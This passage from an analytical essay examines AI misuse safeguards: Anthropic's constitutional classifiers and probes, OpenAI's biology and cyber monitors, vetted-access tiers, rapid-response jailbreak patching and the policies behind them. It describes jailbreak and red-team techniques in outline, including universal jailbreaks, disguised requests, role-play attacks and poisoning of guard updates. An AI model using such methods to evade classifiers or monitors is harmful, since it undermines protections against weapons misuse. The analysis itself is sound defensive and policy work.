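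Sharma and colleagues estimated that the system added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model, based on Anthropic's published prices and the average length of 1,000 real exchanges. Most of the added cost came from the input classifier, because the average input was over 19,000 tokens long and the average answer about 600.

### A week of public attacks

On 3 February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of the system meant to block answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Over the next week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it in more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Sharma and colleagues judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that drew detailed answers to all eight questions. They considered a second participant's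 strategy borderline.

The attackers had some unusual advantages. An automated grader showed them whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real poisoner would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though on a live product it could have investigated people who repeatedly triggered them and updated the system. But the attackers put in roughly as much effort as those in the earlier bounty, which ended without a universal jailbreak. The questions and feedback differed between the two events, so it is hard to say how much of the change came from making the classifiers more tolerant. The 3,000 hours are incomplete evidence of robustness without the sixth day of the demonstration.

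### The next generation

In January 2026, Sharma and colleagues described a second generation of the classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, with Hoagy Cunningham and Jerry Wei as first authors. They had attacked their own earlier design and found it weak because neither of its classifiers saw the whole conversation. An answer that looks harmless by itself can be plainly dangerous when read with the question.

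Getting round the classifiers in this way often made the main model less competent. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74 per cent to 32 per cent under one attack and to 49 per cent under another. Sharma and colleagues found the difference between the two attacks worrying because it suggests that attackers could find a disguise that weakens the model less.

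An "exchange classifier", which reads each part of the answer together with the question, replaced the separate input and output classifiers. Red-teamers found serious weaknesses at half the previous rate, but the new classifier cost 50 per cent more to run than the older pair. The rest of the work went into making it cheaper.

The team first arranged the classifiers in a cascade. A small classifier screened every exchange and passed about a tenth of the traffic to a larger one, which made the final decision. The small classifier could be set to flag exchanges readily, because a false alarm led to a check by the larger classifier instead of a refusal. The cascade, together with more efficient software and newer models, cut the cost to less than a fifth of the exchange classifier's.

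They then replaced the first stage with a linear probe. When a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, at each layer. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. The main model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against about 8 billion for even a small separate classifier.

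The probe faces the same training problem as the old output classifier. Imagine two answers that open with the same paragraph on laboratory safety, after which one goes on to describe how to purify a nerve agent. The first has the label "harmful" and the second "harmless", so ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50 per cent estimate all through the innocent opening. Sharma and colleagues instead weight the error at each token in proportion to

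exp(z / τ)

where z is the probe's score for harm, averaged over the latest 16 tokens, and τ sets how sharply the weighting favours high scores. A token that the probe considers harmless then hardly counts, so the probe can leave the opening alone and react when the text turns dangerous. A confident false alarm in a harmless answer carries a heavy penalty.

The final system runs the probe on all traffic and sends about 5.5 per cent of it to a larger classifier. For those exchanges, it combines the two scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. The combined score works better than either alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

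Anthropic's researchers red-teamed all four designs in a similar way on eight CBRN questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

| Design | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Requests blocked per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 730 |
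| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 queries | 380 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 queries | 360 |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 queries | 500 |

The most impressive result is the drop in computing overhead. Anthropic says the final system adds roughly 1 per cent to the compute needed to run the model, compared with 23.7 per cent for the first generation.

The improvement in refusals is less clear. In a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the final system flagged 0.05 per cent of requests, or at most 500 harmless ones per million. Anthropic calls this an 87 per cent drop from the original classifiers' 0.38 per cent in 2025. But when the researchers rebuilt the older design for comparison, it blocked only 0.073 per cent of live traffic, which makes the drop about a third. Both intermediate designs blocked fewer requests than the final one, so Anthropic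 seems to have accepted slightly more false positives in exchange for using much less computing power.

The red-teaming result also needs careful interpretation. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak, defined here as a strategy that gets all eight questions answered at half detail. At the older design's rate, their 198,000 queries would have produced between three and four high-risk vulnerabilities. If such discoveries arrive at random, a system no safer than the older design would still produce one or none about one time in nine. The three newer designs together provide firmer evidence, because attackers found eight high-risk vulnerabilities in roughly 993,000 queries, less than half the older rate.

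The bounty participants found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, but Sharma and colleagues also disclose in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. McGraw's warning about penetration tests suggests that the same could well be true of the final system.

### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI reached a similar design by a somewhat different route. It treated ChatGPT agent, and then GPT-5, as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, a threshold in its own policy. The GPT-5 system card describes the safeguards OpenAI added as a result.

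OpenAI sorts biological content into three groups. It trains the model to refuse all requests about weaponization, which has hardly any legitimate use. The second group, high-risk "dual-use" biology, covers detailed help with modifying or growing dangerous organisms. Such help could serve a vaccine laboratory or an attacker, so the model should give only general answers. The model may give ordinary scientific explanations, which form the third group. Training alone prevents most unsafe responses, but not all of them. On a set of difficult prompts from red-teamers with relevant doctorates, GPT-5's reasoning version gave a safe response 92 per cent of the time, up from 83 per cent for the earlier o3 model.

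Two monitors handle what remains. A fast classifier decides whether an exchange concerns biology and passes biological content to a reasoning model, which decides which of the three groups it belongs to and whether the user may see it. The system covers all traffic to GPT-5's reasoning versions and checks users' messages, the model's calls to outside tools and its final answers. OpenAI's first stage only has to detect a subject, while Anthropic's tries to detect harm. Detecting a subject is easier and perhaps makes the classifier harder to fool, but it also sends harmless material, such as a student's homework on cell division, to the second stage.

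OpenAI reported that in earlier tests for ChatGPT agent, its reasoning monitor caught 84 per cent of the content it should have caught, and 65 per cent of its flags were correct. OpenAI filled the test with borderline cases and jailbreaks that had fooled a previous monitor, so the figures don't show how often the monitor errs with ordinary users. The company says it put catching dangerous content ahead of avoiding false alarms, and that the monitors will sometimes block safe uses.

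OpenAI also tested GPT-5 with 19 biologists, who spent about 380 hours over ten days looking for ways around its safeguards in the API, the interface through which other businesses use the model. They reported 46 possible jailbreaks. OpenAI judged that three of these contained information of practical use for a biological weapon and said that its monitor would have blocked all three.

OpenAI also monitors accounts, because it expects that anyone trying to cause severe biological harm would have to probe the model for weeks or months. Automated systems and human reviewers, including specialists in biological threats, look for such users. OpenAI bans them and may report extreme cases to the police. Even a successful jailbreak is less useful if the attacker loses the account while developing it.

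This is harder when the user reaches the model through another company's product. OpenAI sees only the developer's account, which may serve thousands of people, so it lets developers attach an identifier to each end user. OpenAI can then block one person without cutting off everyone else. If an application repeatedly sends harmful biological requests and its developer declines to use the identifier, OpenAI may withdraw access.

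By April 2026, OpenAI had built a parallel system for cybersecurity. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a topic classifier, a second model that judges the risk, and graded penalties for suspicious accounts, from closer monitoring to a ban. Experts also tested the biological safeguards again. Sustained attacks could still get the model itself to misbehave, but OpenAI says the full safeguards blocked every severe jailbreak it had verified. The cyber safeguards did worse in outside testing, where the UK AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak in six hours.

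OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that it had strengthened its cyber safeguards at every launch since February 2026, and that for GPT-5.6 it had added classifiers that read the model's activations, much as Anthropic's probe does.

### Different access for vetted users

These safeguards hinder a biologist who works on vaccines more than someone who wants help with a wedding speech. If a company loosens the classifier for the biologist, it loosens it for everyone. OpenAI tries to avoid this by identifying users like the biologist, so that it can loosen the classifier only for them.

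With GPT-5, OpenAI announced a programme for selected life-science and biodefence organisations. OpenAI checks applicants' purpose, biosafety and security, then gives them a version that answers dual-use questions in detail but still refuses to help with weaponization. The equivalent in cybersecurity is Trusted Access for Cyber, through which OpenAI verifies the identity of defenders and businesses before offering them riskier abilities. OpenAI judged GPT-5.5 a large enough advance to reserve some work for this group, including large-scale automated searches for software flaws and chaining several flaws into one attack.

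OpenAI also asked a council of security advisers where its blocks would hinder honest work. The advisers thought much research on software flaws should stay open to everyone if people did it on their own systems, on open-source code or in a test environment. But they agreed that some advanced defensive work was too sensitive for general release.

The gap between the tiers grew with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the public version can review code for security but will not create exploits, which are working attacks on a flaw. Trusted users in the Daybreak programme are due to get more access later. Anthropic has made a similar split between Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

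Vetting shifts some of the risk to the organisations that are admitted. OpenAI acknowledges that its safety now depends partly on their security, since an attacker who takes over a trusted account would gain its privileges. Independent researchers may also find it harder than employees of a large company to prove they can be trusted.

Vetted access matters to the visible-fix thesis mainly because it lets the company keep the public classifier strict while losing less business. The customers who trigger a biology or cyber classifier most often are also likely to be among those with the strongest commercial reasons to complain, and vetted access gives them their own tier. Better classifiers may also ease the conflict between strictness and business. OpenAI claims that Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones, though this is again OpenAI's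 evaluation of its own work.

### Paying for protection that few users notice

Anthropic and OpenAI spent money on computing and staff, and refused some legitimate requests, to stop a kind of misuse that hardly any of their customers would attempt or hear about. This counts against the thesis that companies pay only for safety that outsiders can see.

The computing cost was substantial at first. A company that spent $100 million a year running a model would have paid nearly $24 million more under the 2025 estimate, but only about $1 million more under the 2026 estimate. The staff cost is harder to measure, but Anthropic's first paper had 43 authors and its second had 29, including senior researchers who could have worked on something else. OpenAI pays for people to review accounts as well as for the monitors.

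Some of the cost is less telling than it looks. The version that blocked 44 per cent of traffic was an experiment, and Sharma and colleagues later wrote that the overhead and refusals of its successor had limited how practical it was to deploy. By 2026, the bill had become small enough that a company might pay it with little concern for the harm prevented. In the terms of the toy model, C had fallen sharply, and a company with a very low s could now find the safeguard worthwhile. The better evidence of willingness to pay is the period before that, when Anthropic funded the research without knowing that the cost would fall so far. (Why the companies began paying is a separate matter, and both had made commitments in their own policies.)

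A defender of the thesis could reply that Anthropic made robustness visible by publishing its test results. Most users will never try to get a nerve-agent recipe out of Claude, but a journalist can report that the classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent, and a cautious customer can put the figure in a purchasing document. Anthropic published a paper on its first system, invited the public to attack the classifiers for a week and announced the winners by name.

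The reply has some force, but the results were not pure advertising. Anthropic also published the prototype's 44 per cent refusal rate and the universal jailbreak from its demonstration. A company interested only in good publicity could have left out the refusal rate, and might have avoided the jailbreak by not holding the demonstration. Customers also cannot check most of the numbers, and few would have noticed that the 87 per cent drop in refusals shrinks to about a third under a different comparison from the same research.

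Announcing a safeguard doesn't by itself show its effect, though, so it is more useful to ask which spending produced a result that could impress anyone. The classifiers come with attack success rates and hours of red-teaming. OpenAI's account reviewers are a harder case for the thesis, because the company publicly says they exist but gives customers no comparable measure of how much misuse they prevent.

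## The argument for fast patching

Attackers have bypassed many of the safeguards described so far, including the classifiers that Anthropic opened to public attack in February 2025. If every defence sometimes fails, a company also needs to notice failures and repair them quickly. On this view, patching is part of maintaining a safeguard, and a company may patch quickly to reduce harm as well as embarrassment.

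*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a research programme. Peng and colleagues doubted that anyone would soon build a model that couldn't be jailbroken. Attackers had publicly defeated some of the best defences within hours of release, and a decade of research on a similar problem in computer vision had produced little progress. They proposed that companies watch for new jailbreaks and learn to block a whole class of them after seeing only a few examples. One of the five authors, Mrinank Sharma, later worked on systemic safeguards as first author of Anthropic's original paper on constitutional classifiers.

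### From one example to a thousand

Suppose the company has one working example of the jailbreak about the fictional chemist. Under rapid response, a language model summarises the trick and writes many new prompts that use it to ask for other harmful things. Peng and colleagues call this step "jailbreak proliferation", and in their main experiments the model made 1,000 attempts for each kind of attack. The company then updates its defence using the new prompts mixed with harmless ones. In the most successful version, the defence is a small input classifier, called a guard model, so the company doesn't have to change the chatbot.

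Peng and colleagues built a test called RapidResponseBench to measure how well this works. It covers six attack strategies from the research literature and three chatbot models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, each behind a guard from Meta called Llama Guard 2. A defence sees a few successful examples of each strategy, and the benchmark then measures its performance on

- new attacks that use the same strategy to make different harmful requests
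- attacks that use an altered version of the strategy, which the defence has not seen
- ordinary requests that people had sent to ChatGPT, to see how many the system refuses.

Of the five defences, one used text-matching rules written by a language model, and another added a safety reminder to the end of each prompt. A third converted prompts into lists of numbers and trained a simple statistical classifier on them. The other two used the guard model. One showed it the five most similar known attacks each time, and the other fine-tuned it, which means training it further, on the new prompts.

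Fine-tuning the guard worked best. After one example of each strategy, it cut the attack success rate by an average of 99.6 per cent for familiar attacks and 93.6 per cent for altered ones. The text-matching rules cut the success rate of familiar attacks more than 15-fold, but they lost much more of their effect than fine-tuning did when the attacks changed.

The extra prompts account for much of the improvement. When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned the guard on the original examples alone, about 12 per cent of attacks still succeeded across the familiar and altered sets. With 1,000 proliferation attempts per strategy, about 1.3 per cent succeeded. Using a more capable model to write the prompts also helped the fine-tuned guard, though less consistently.

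After fine-tuning, the guard refused only slightly more harmless requests, partly because Peng and colleagues then reset its threshold to keep the refusal rate steady. They also suspect the guard benefited from training on requests from the same collection they used to test it.

A more serious limitation is that the benchmark, like Anthropic's synthetic test, uses a fixed list of attacks. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know about rapid response might design jailbreaks to get past it. The benchmark therefore shows that a guard can learn a lot from one example, but it is weaker evidence of how long the repair would last.

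### Rapid repair in a commercial product

A guard model that nobody updates can miss many harmful requests. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, found that a version of Llama Guard blocked 72 per cent of harmful requests when they were plainly worded, but between 12 and 50 per cent when they were disguised, depending on which of three methods was used.

The best-documented commercial system comes from Sangfor Technologies, a Shenzhen security company that sells a guard for other businesses' chatbots. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes its method, which is much like rapid response. Staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples, which language models use to write about 4,000 harmful and harmless training examples. The system checks these, keeps all those the current guard gets wrong or is unsure about, plus some easier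 ones, and then trains a new guard.

Each repair takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time. Repairs took 40 to 90 hours when Sangfor's staff did them by hand. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, so staff took over. These are the company's own figures, and people who attack a bank's chatbot may be less persistent than people seeking weapons information from a leading model. But the system handled threats that had got past the guard in live use, which is a harder test than a benchmark.

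Anthropic appears to use rapid response too. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Poison*, say the company adopted it in its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards, a set of stronger protections for its more capable models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, complain that policymakers and the public cannot see how quickly the leading companies make repairs, and propose publishing repair times for each model.

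### How much misuse happens before the fix

People can keep using a jailbreak until the company notices it, prepares a repair and deploys it. If the rate of use is steady,

harmful uses before the fix = uses per day × (days to notice + days to repair + days to deploy)

Suppose someone posts a jailbreak publicly, people use it for harm 200 times a day, and the company notices after one day. Another attacker keeps a different jailbreak private and uses it five times a day for 200 days before anyone notices. These rates of use and times to notice are invented. Repair takes four days by hand or one day with automation, roughly the slow ends of Sangfor's two ranges, and deployment takes another day.

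| Jailbreak | Uses per day | Days to notice | Harmful uses with a four-day repair | Harmful uses with a one-day repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 200 | 1 | 1,200 | 600 |
| Private | 5 | 200 | 1,025 | 1,010 |

The faster repair halves the misuse of the public jailbreak but prevents only 15 of the 1,025 uses of the private one. To prevent more of the private uses, the company would have to detect the jailbreak sooner. The comparison also favors patching because it counts every use equally, when someone who keeps a jailbreak secret for months probably has a more serious purpose than most people who copy one from Reddit.

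Quick repairs to public jailbreaks are weak evidence of a company's motives, because a company that cares about harm would make them and so would one that only wants the bad publicity to stop. Spending on the search for private jailbreaks is better evidence of concern about harm, because a company concerned only with publicity has little reason to find them sooner.

Public jailbreaks also spread, so patching them early is more valuable than it appears from the table. If people used a jailbreak ten times on the first day and daily use then doubled each day, they would use it 70 times in three days and 630 times in six. Patching it after three days instead of six would therefore prevent almost 90 per cent of the misuse.

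Fast patching works best when the person who finds a jailbreak tells only the company, because the company then learns of it before many people can use it. Software researchers have traditionally waited a few months before publishing a flaw so that the vendor can fix it. But many people who find jailbreaks post them on X, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, and some researchers publish flaws to force a quick fix. Publishing a jailbreak helps the company notice it sooner but also increases how often it is used each day.

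All of this concerns one jailbreak, and attackers will look for another when it stops working. If they need *a* days to find the next one after each fix, and the company needs *f* days to notice and fix it, some jailbreak works for this share of the time:

f / (a + f)

If attackers need only one day to find a jailbreak, cutting *f* from six days to three lowers the share from 86 to 75 per cent. If they need 30 days, the same cut nearly halves the share, from 17 to 9 per cent. So patching does more good when jailbreaks are hard to find, and a good classifier is meant to make them hard to find. On this simple model, a company that relies on quick patches has more reason to invest in systemic safeguards.

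### When patching is enough

Peng and colleagues thought rapid response would prevent real misuse only under certain conditions, the most basic being that somebody notices the attack. Their benchmark assumes that the company can recognise harmful answers after sending them, even if it cannot check them fast enough to block them. They suggest bug bounties and monitoring to find jailbreaks early. Monitoring should work best if most people who discover jailbreaks mean well and use techniques similar to those of malicious users.

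Yang and colleagues tried to spot new jailbreaks automatically with a detector that flags prompts unlike those in the guard's training data. In their own tests, it caught 95.5 per cent of unfamiliar jailbreaks, and 96.8 per cent of its flags were correct. Ming and colleagues got much worse results when they tried it on Sangfor's threats. It flagged no examples of two kinds of misinformation and only 20 to 60 per cent of the examples of four other threats. They were comparing it with their own product, so they had some reason to prefer this result. But their explanation for the missed misinformation, that the requests looked like ordinary traffic, is plausible, because a harmful question can look normal.

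Sangfor still relies on people to find new jailbreak techniques, through customer feedback, internal red-teaming, research papers and security forums. It also searches automatically for unfamiliar topics, but the search alerts staff only when it finds at least 30 similar conversations, so someone who used an unpublished jailbreak a few times would probably go unnoticed. Publicity doesn't guarantee a quick fix either, as the long-lived ChatGPT jailbreaks of 2023 showed.

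Patching also works only if later attacks resemble the one the company has seen. The results on altered attacks are encouraging, and Sangfor's repaired guard also scored between 92 and 97 on versions of three jailbreak techniques from academic papers. The scale runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed threats and false alarms.

Repairs did much less for unrelated attacks. Ming and colleagues report the guard's scores after each of six repairs, including on threats it had not yet trained on. Its score on requests disguised in mathematical notation rose only from 58 to 69 over the first five repairs, which dealt with other threats, then jumped to 97 after the sixth, which dealt with that disguise. A guard can learn about a whole family of attacks from one example, but somebody still has to discover each family.

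A patch also has to avoid disrupting ordinary users, and it can do this better than patching's reputation suggests. In one test, Sangfor's original guard blocked 67 per cent of harmless role-play requests, apparently because it treated role play itself as suspicious, much as Claude v1.3 seemed to. After training on both harmful and harmless role play, the guard blocked under 2 per cent of harmless requests and still caught about 98 per cent of harmful ones. Anthropic's repair to Fable 5, however, blocked more harmless coding requests, so the outcome probably depends on how closely the legitimate work resembles the attack.

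Huang and colleagues found that attackers can corrupt automatic updates with planted examples, making the guard block harmless requests or miss harmful ones. Partly to prevent this, Sangfor has a person confirm every threat, even though this causes a delay.

The last condition matters most for CBRN weapons. A repair cannot take back an answer the model has already given, so patching makes sense as the main defence only if a single success is not catastrophic. Suppose people use the public jailbreak to write scam emails, and each use causes $50 of harm on average. The faster repair in the example would prevent $30,000 of harm, and the remaining $30,000 might be tolerable. But if one of the first 600 uses gives someone the missing step for a chemical weapon, repairing the jailbreak in three days instead of six would still be too late to withhold that step.

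Many dangerous projects need more than one answer, though. Peng and colleagues say rapid response has a better chance when an attacker needs help over a long period, or when people try a jailbreak on mild requests before using it for something dangerous. A novice who needs advice through 60 days of laboratory work would lose that help if the jailbreak stopped working on the sixth day. But if the novice could predict all the questions, they could ask them on the first day and save the answers. Patching therefore helps more against someone who will run into unexpected difficulties. It hardly helps once an attacker who needs only one software flaw has found it.

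### Removing a bug and moving a boundary

Software engineers can often fix a flaw more completely than AI developers can, because they can identify the faulty code and correct it. If a program crashes on long names because a programmer forgot to check the length, adding the check fixes that mistake for any name an attacker types. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) describes CodeMender, a Google system that aims for this kind of repair. It looks for the underlying cause of a vulnerability and writes a patch, which other AI agents review before a person approves it. Software patches can still fail, and McGraw's complaint about "penetrate and patch" was that a program may have many other holes.

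Developers can't patch a guard model against one jailbreak without affecting how it treats other prompts, because it has learned from examples which prompts to block and which to allow. Training it on a new jailbreak leads it to block similar prompts too. These may include some harmless ones, and the training may also change how the model treats dissimilar prompts that nobody was checking.

One of Sangfor's repairs likely weakened its guard against a different threat. After the repair, which targeted misinformation about territory, the guard's score on a set of mathematically disguised attacks fell from 78 to 71. To limit such damage, the company trains each new guard from the same starting model on the examples from every past repair. The system rejects any guard that loses more than five points on an earlier threat. This protects old repairs, but the check can't cover attacks that nobody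 has found yet.

A guard trained on a single jailbreak and its variants can block attacks that nobody has written yet, whereas correcting one line of code usually fixes only one bug. A company that runs its model on its own servers can also update the guard for all users at once, without waiting for customers to install anything. However, the company has less assurance that the problem is gone than it would after an ordinary software patch.

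Google has used the difference between jailbreaks and ordinary security flaws to justify handling them separately. It excluded jailbreaks from the bug bounty it launched for its AI products in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes the company's view that a reward programme isn't "the right format" for problems with a model's content. Google executives Kotsovinos and Flynn asked people to report such problems through feedback tools in the products, which they said collect the details that Google's teams need for "long-term, model-wide safety training".

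Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Google as saying that fixes require "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", but they disagree. They argue that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples, and Peng and colleagues found this on their benchmark.

The two sides seem to have different repairs in mind. Google may well be right that it takes a long time to change what the main model will answer across every subject and phrasing, but Sangfor needed only about a day to retrain a small guard. The guard doesn't fix the main model's weakness, so the longer work is still worth doing, but a company can block many of the attacks in the meantime. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore have the better case on whether a jailbreak report can lead to a quick and useful fix. The evidence is weaker on whether such a fix would hold against an attacker who keeps adapting.

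Google also had trouble deciding what counts as a new jailbreak. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* describes planned research grants to learn how to classify the impact of jailbreaks and recognise duplicate reports. Duplicate reports of a software bug can usually be traced to the same code, but whether two different role-play prompts are one jailbreak or two depends on how the guard generalises. Rapid response offers a rough test, which is to train the guard on the first prompt and see whether it then blocks the second.

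## What led companies to pay for systemic safeguards

By the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI were both running costly safeguards against biological misuse. Both companies had written down what they would do if a model became dangerous enough, and they acted when they expected their next models to reach that point. This order of events fits rather poorly with the conditional reading of the visible-fix thesis, on which companies invest in robustness once outsiders can measure it or penalise its absence. The spending would fit that reading if a notorious jailbreak, a new law or a customer backlash had come first.

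### Promises made in advance

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, by which the company originally meant events on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The first version, dated 19 September 2023, sorted models and safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on laboratory biosafety levels (Anthropic, 2023). It put Claude 2 at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are too unreliable to add much risk. A model that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse would need ASL-3 safeguards. If Anthropic couldn't provide them in time, it would pause training or delay the release.

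Anthropic's ASL-3 promises combined patches and systemic safeguards in one plan from the beginning, and covered much of what the company later built. Anthropic promised to use classifiers or similar technology to detect attempts at catastrophic misuse, and to have world-class experts spend dozens of hours attacking the model on each dangerous subject. It also promised to patch dangerous jailbreaks promptly, for example in half the time in which they could realistically lead to a catastrophe. The company would then have 30 days to fix a jailbreak that might do so in 60.

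People had been sharing ChatGPT jailbreaks for most of a year by then, and Anthropic mentioned jailbreaks among the flaws it would have to repair. But jailbreaks like DAN were unlikely to have been a reason for the ASL-3 rule, because a model's capabilities triggered it, and Anthropic thought no existing model had reached that point.

Government pressure is harder to rule out as a reason. Anthropic and other companies had made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, and Anthropic wrote that its ASL-2 measures overlapped substantially with them. It also acknowledged the influence of policy proposals in Britain, the European Union and the United States. Anthropic knew that officials were interested, although none could have punished it for leaving classifiers out.

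In 2023, Anthropic was already using a classifier to identify harmful prompts and answers on Claude.ai and in its API. Its October 2024 plan for the stronger system, still listed in the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026), had four layers: controls on who gets access, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring of finished answers, and rapid response to new jailbreaks. The plan was explicitly non-binding, but it described a classifier that would update its score as the model wrote each answer. Sharma and colleagues published their paper on such a classifier three months later.

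Sharma and colleagues wrote in that paper that they did the work under the policy's commitments. The February 2025 announcement gave a reason closer to the company's business. Anthropic could release more capable models only if it kept their risks acceptable, and jailbreaks undermined the safeguards meant to do this. Sharma and colleagues said they wanted better defences so that the company could safely deploy those models.

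### Acting on a forecast

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that same month, was well below Anthropic's threshold for CBRN weapons, which a model reaches if it can significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, make or use such weapons. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet had improved on some related tests. Anthropic decided after the launch to give its next top model the stronger safeguards even if it hadn't established that the model needed them, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The company wanted the safeguards ready before they were necessary, and wanted to start learning what would go wrong.

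In May, Anthropic (2025) offered outside researchers up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of classifiers it had not yet deployed. It activated its ASL-3 standard with Claude Opus 4 on 22 May. The deployment part requires Anthropic to show that a model is "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous ability. To do so, it has to map the threats, build several layers of defence, test them, monitor use and repair jailbreaks quickly. It also needs rules for trusted users and for models running on other companies' systems.

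Anthropic itself decides whether it has met the standard. The 2023 policy suggested a minimum number of hours for expert attacks. By 2025 the company specified neither a number of hours nor a pass mark, saying that the right threshold depends on how well it can monitor use and respond to jailbreaks.

The evidence that Opus 4 was dangerous was inconclusive. The model clearly outperformed its predecessor on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers told Anthropic that it behaved differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3 safeguards, and reserved the right to remove them if further tests showed they were unnecessary.

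OpenAI followed a similar path within weeks. Its *Preparedness Framework v2* (April 2025) committed the company not to deploy a model with "High" capability until it had sufficiently minimised the risks. On 18 June, OpenAI announced that it expected upcoming models to reach this level in biology. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, expected some successors of the o3 reasoning model to do so, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) rejects waiting for a biological attack before deciding how much protection is enough.

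OpenAI was already running early versions of its monitoring and account reviews on o3, although it judged o3 below the threshold. On 17 July it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks, and treated it as "High" in biology and chemistry. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes this as a precaution, because OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026, OpenAI took a similar precaution with the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity.

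Neither company named a public jailbreak or a weapons attack as the trigger for any of these steps. Both had obvious reasons to present themselves as farsighted, but Anthropic didn't make up its account afterwards, because it published its first policy 20 months before it activated ASL-3. It's less clear why the companies wrote such rules and then followed them.

### Laws that came later

*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that when Anthropic released Opus 4, the United States had no binding rules for the most advanced models and company safety plans were still voluntary. Three sets of rules have since addressed such plans.

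| Rules | Date | Main demands that bear on misuse |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Published July 2025; the related legal duties began in August 2025 | Assess severe risks, including CBRN, and adopt safeguards that withstand jailbreaking. Filtering inputs and outputs is one suggested measure. |
| California's SB 53 | Signed September 2025; in force from January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and report serious safety incidents. |
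| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025; in force from January 2027 | Publish a similar framework and report serious safety incidents. |

The EU code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It comes closest to requiring a systemic safeguard, but it appeared seven weeks after Anthropic activated ASL-3 and more than five months after the classifier paper. The two American laws came after the code, and neither sets a minimum level of robustness for a company's defences.

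Companies can respond to a law before it exists. The AI Act took effect in August 2024, so Anthropic could foresee European duties of some kind by the time it published its classifier research. But its 2023 policy is older than the final Act, and much of the influence seems to have run from companies to lawmakers. Anthropic (2026) counts it as a success that principles from its policy helped shape early AI rules, including all three in the table. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, also describes company frameworks as a foundation for these rules.

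Anthropic had hoped for this from the beginning. A company that expects regulation has a commercial reason to adopt a standard early and recommend it to legislators, because it can then meet the resulting law with safeguards it has already built. The early investment would then be partly a response to outside pressure that the company was helping to create.

The laws may matter more for keeping safeguards in place. California penalises a company that breaks its published framework, so what was once a voluntary promise can now have legal force. The company still chooses most of what to promise. (Anthropic addresses these requirements through a separate compliance framework, which leaves it freer to revise the Responsible Scaling Policy.)

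### Rising capability

The best evidence that capability mattered comes from Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released together. They had the same launch publicity and largely the same potential customers, but Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 and Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4 had shown much greater ability on CBRN tasks, including ones about acquiring viruses, and more worrying behaviour when experts probed it. Sonnet 4 had improved more modestly and hadn't come near the ASL-3 threshold.

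A company that cared only about publicity would have had little reason to treat the two models differently. The comparison isn't perfect, because Sonnet 4 was the cheaper model, meant for heavier everyday use, and exempting it saved money and spared more users from false positives. But the decision was consistent with Anthropic's test results.

However, we can't tell from a model's capability whether a company invested out of concern for others or for itself. In the toy model from earlier, a company invests when its share of the harm, s × H, exceeds the safeguard's cost, C. If it bears 5 per cent of a harm of 100 and the safeguard costs 20, its share is only 5, so it patches. If a more capable AI model raises the harm to 500, the company's share becomes 25 and it invests, even though it cares no more about the public than before.

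### Commitments that tie safeguards to a launch

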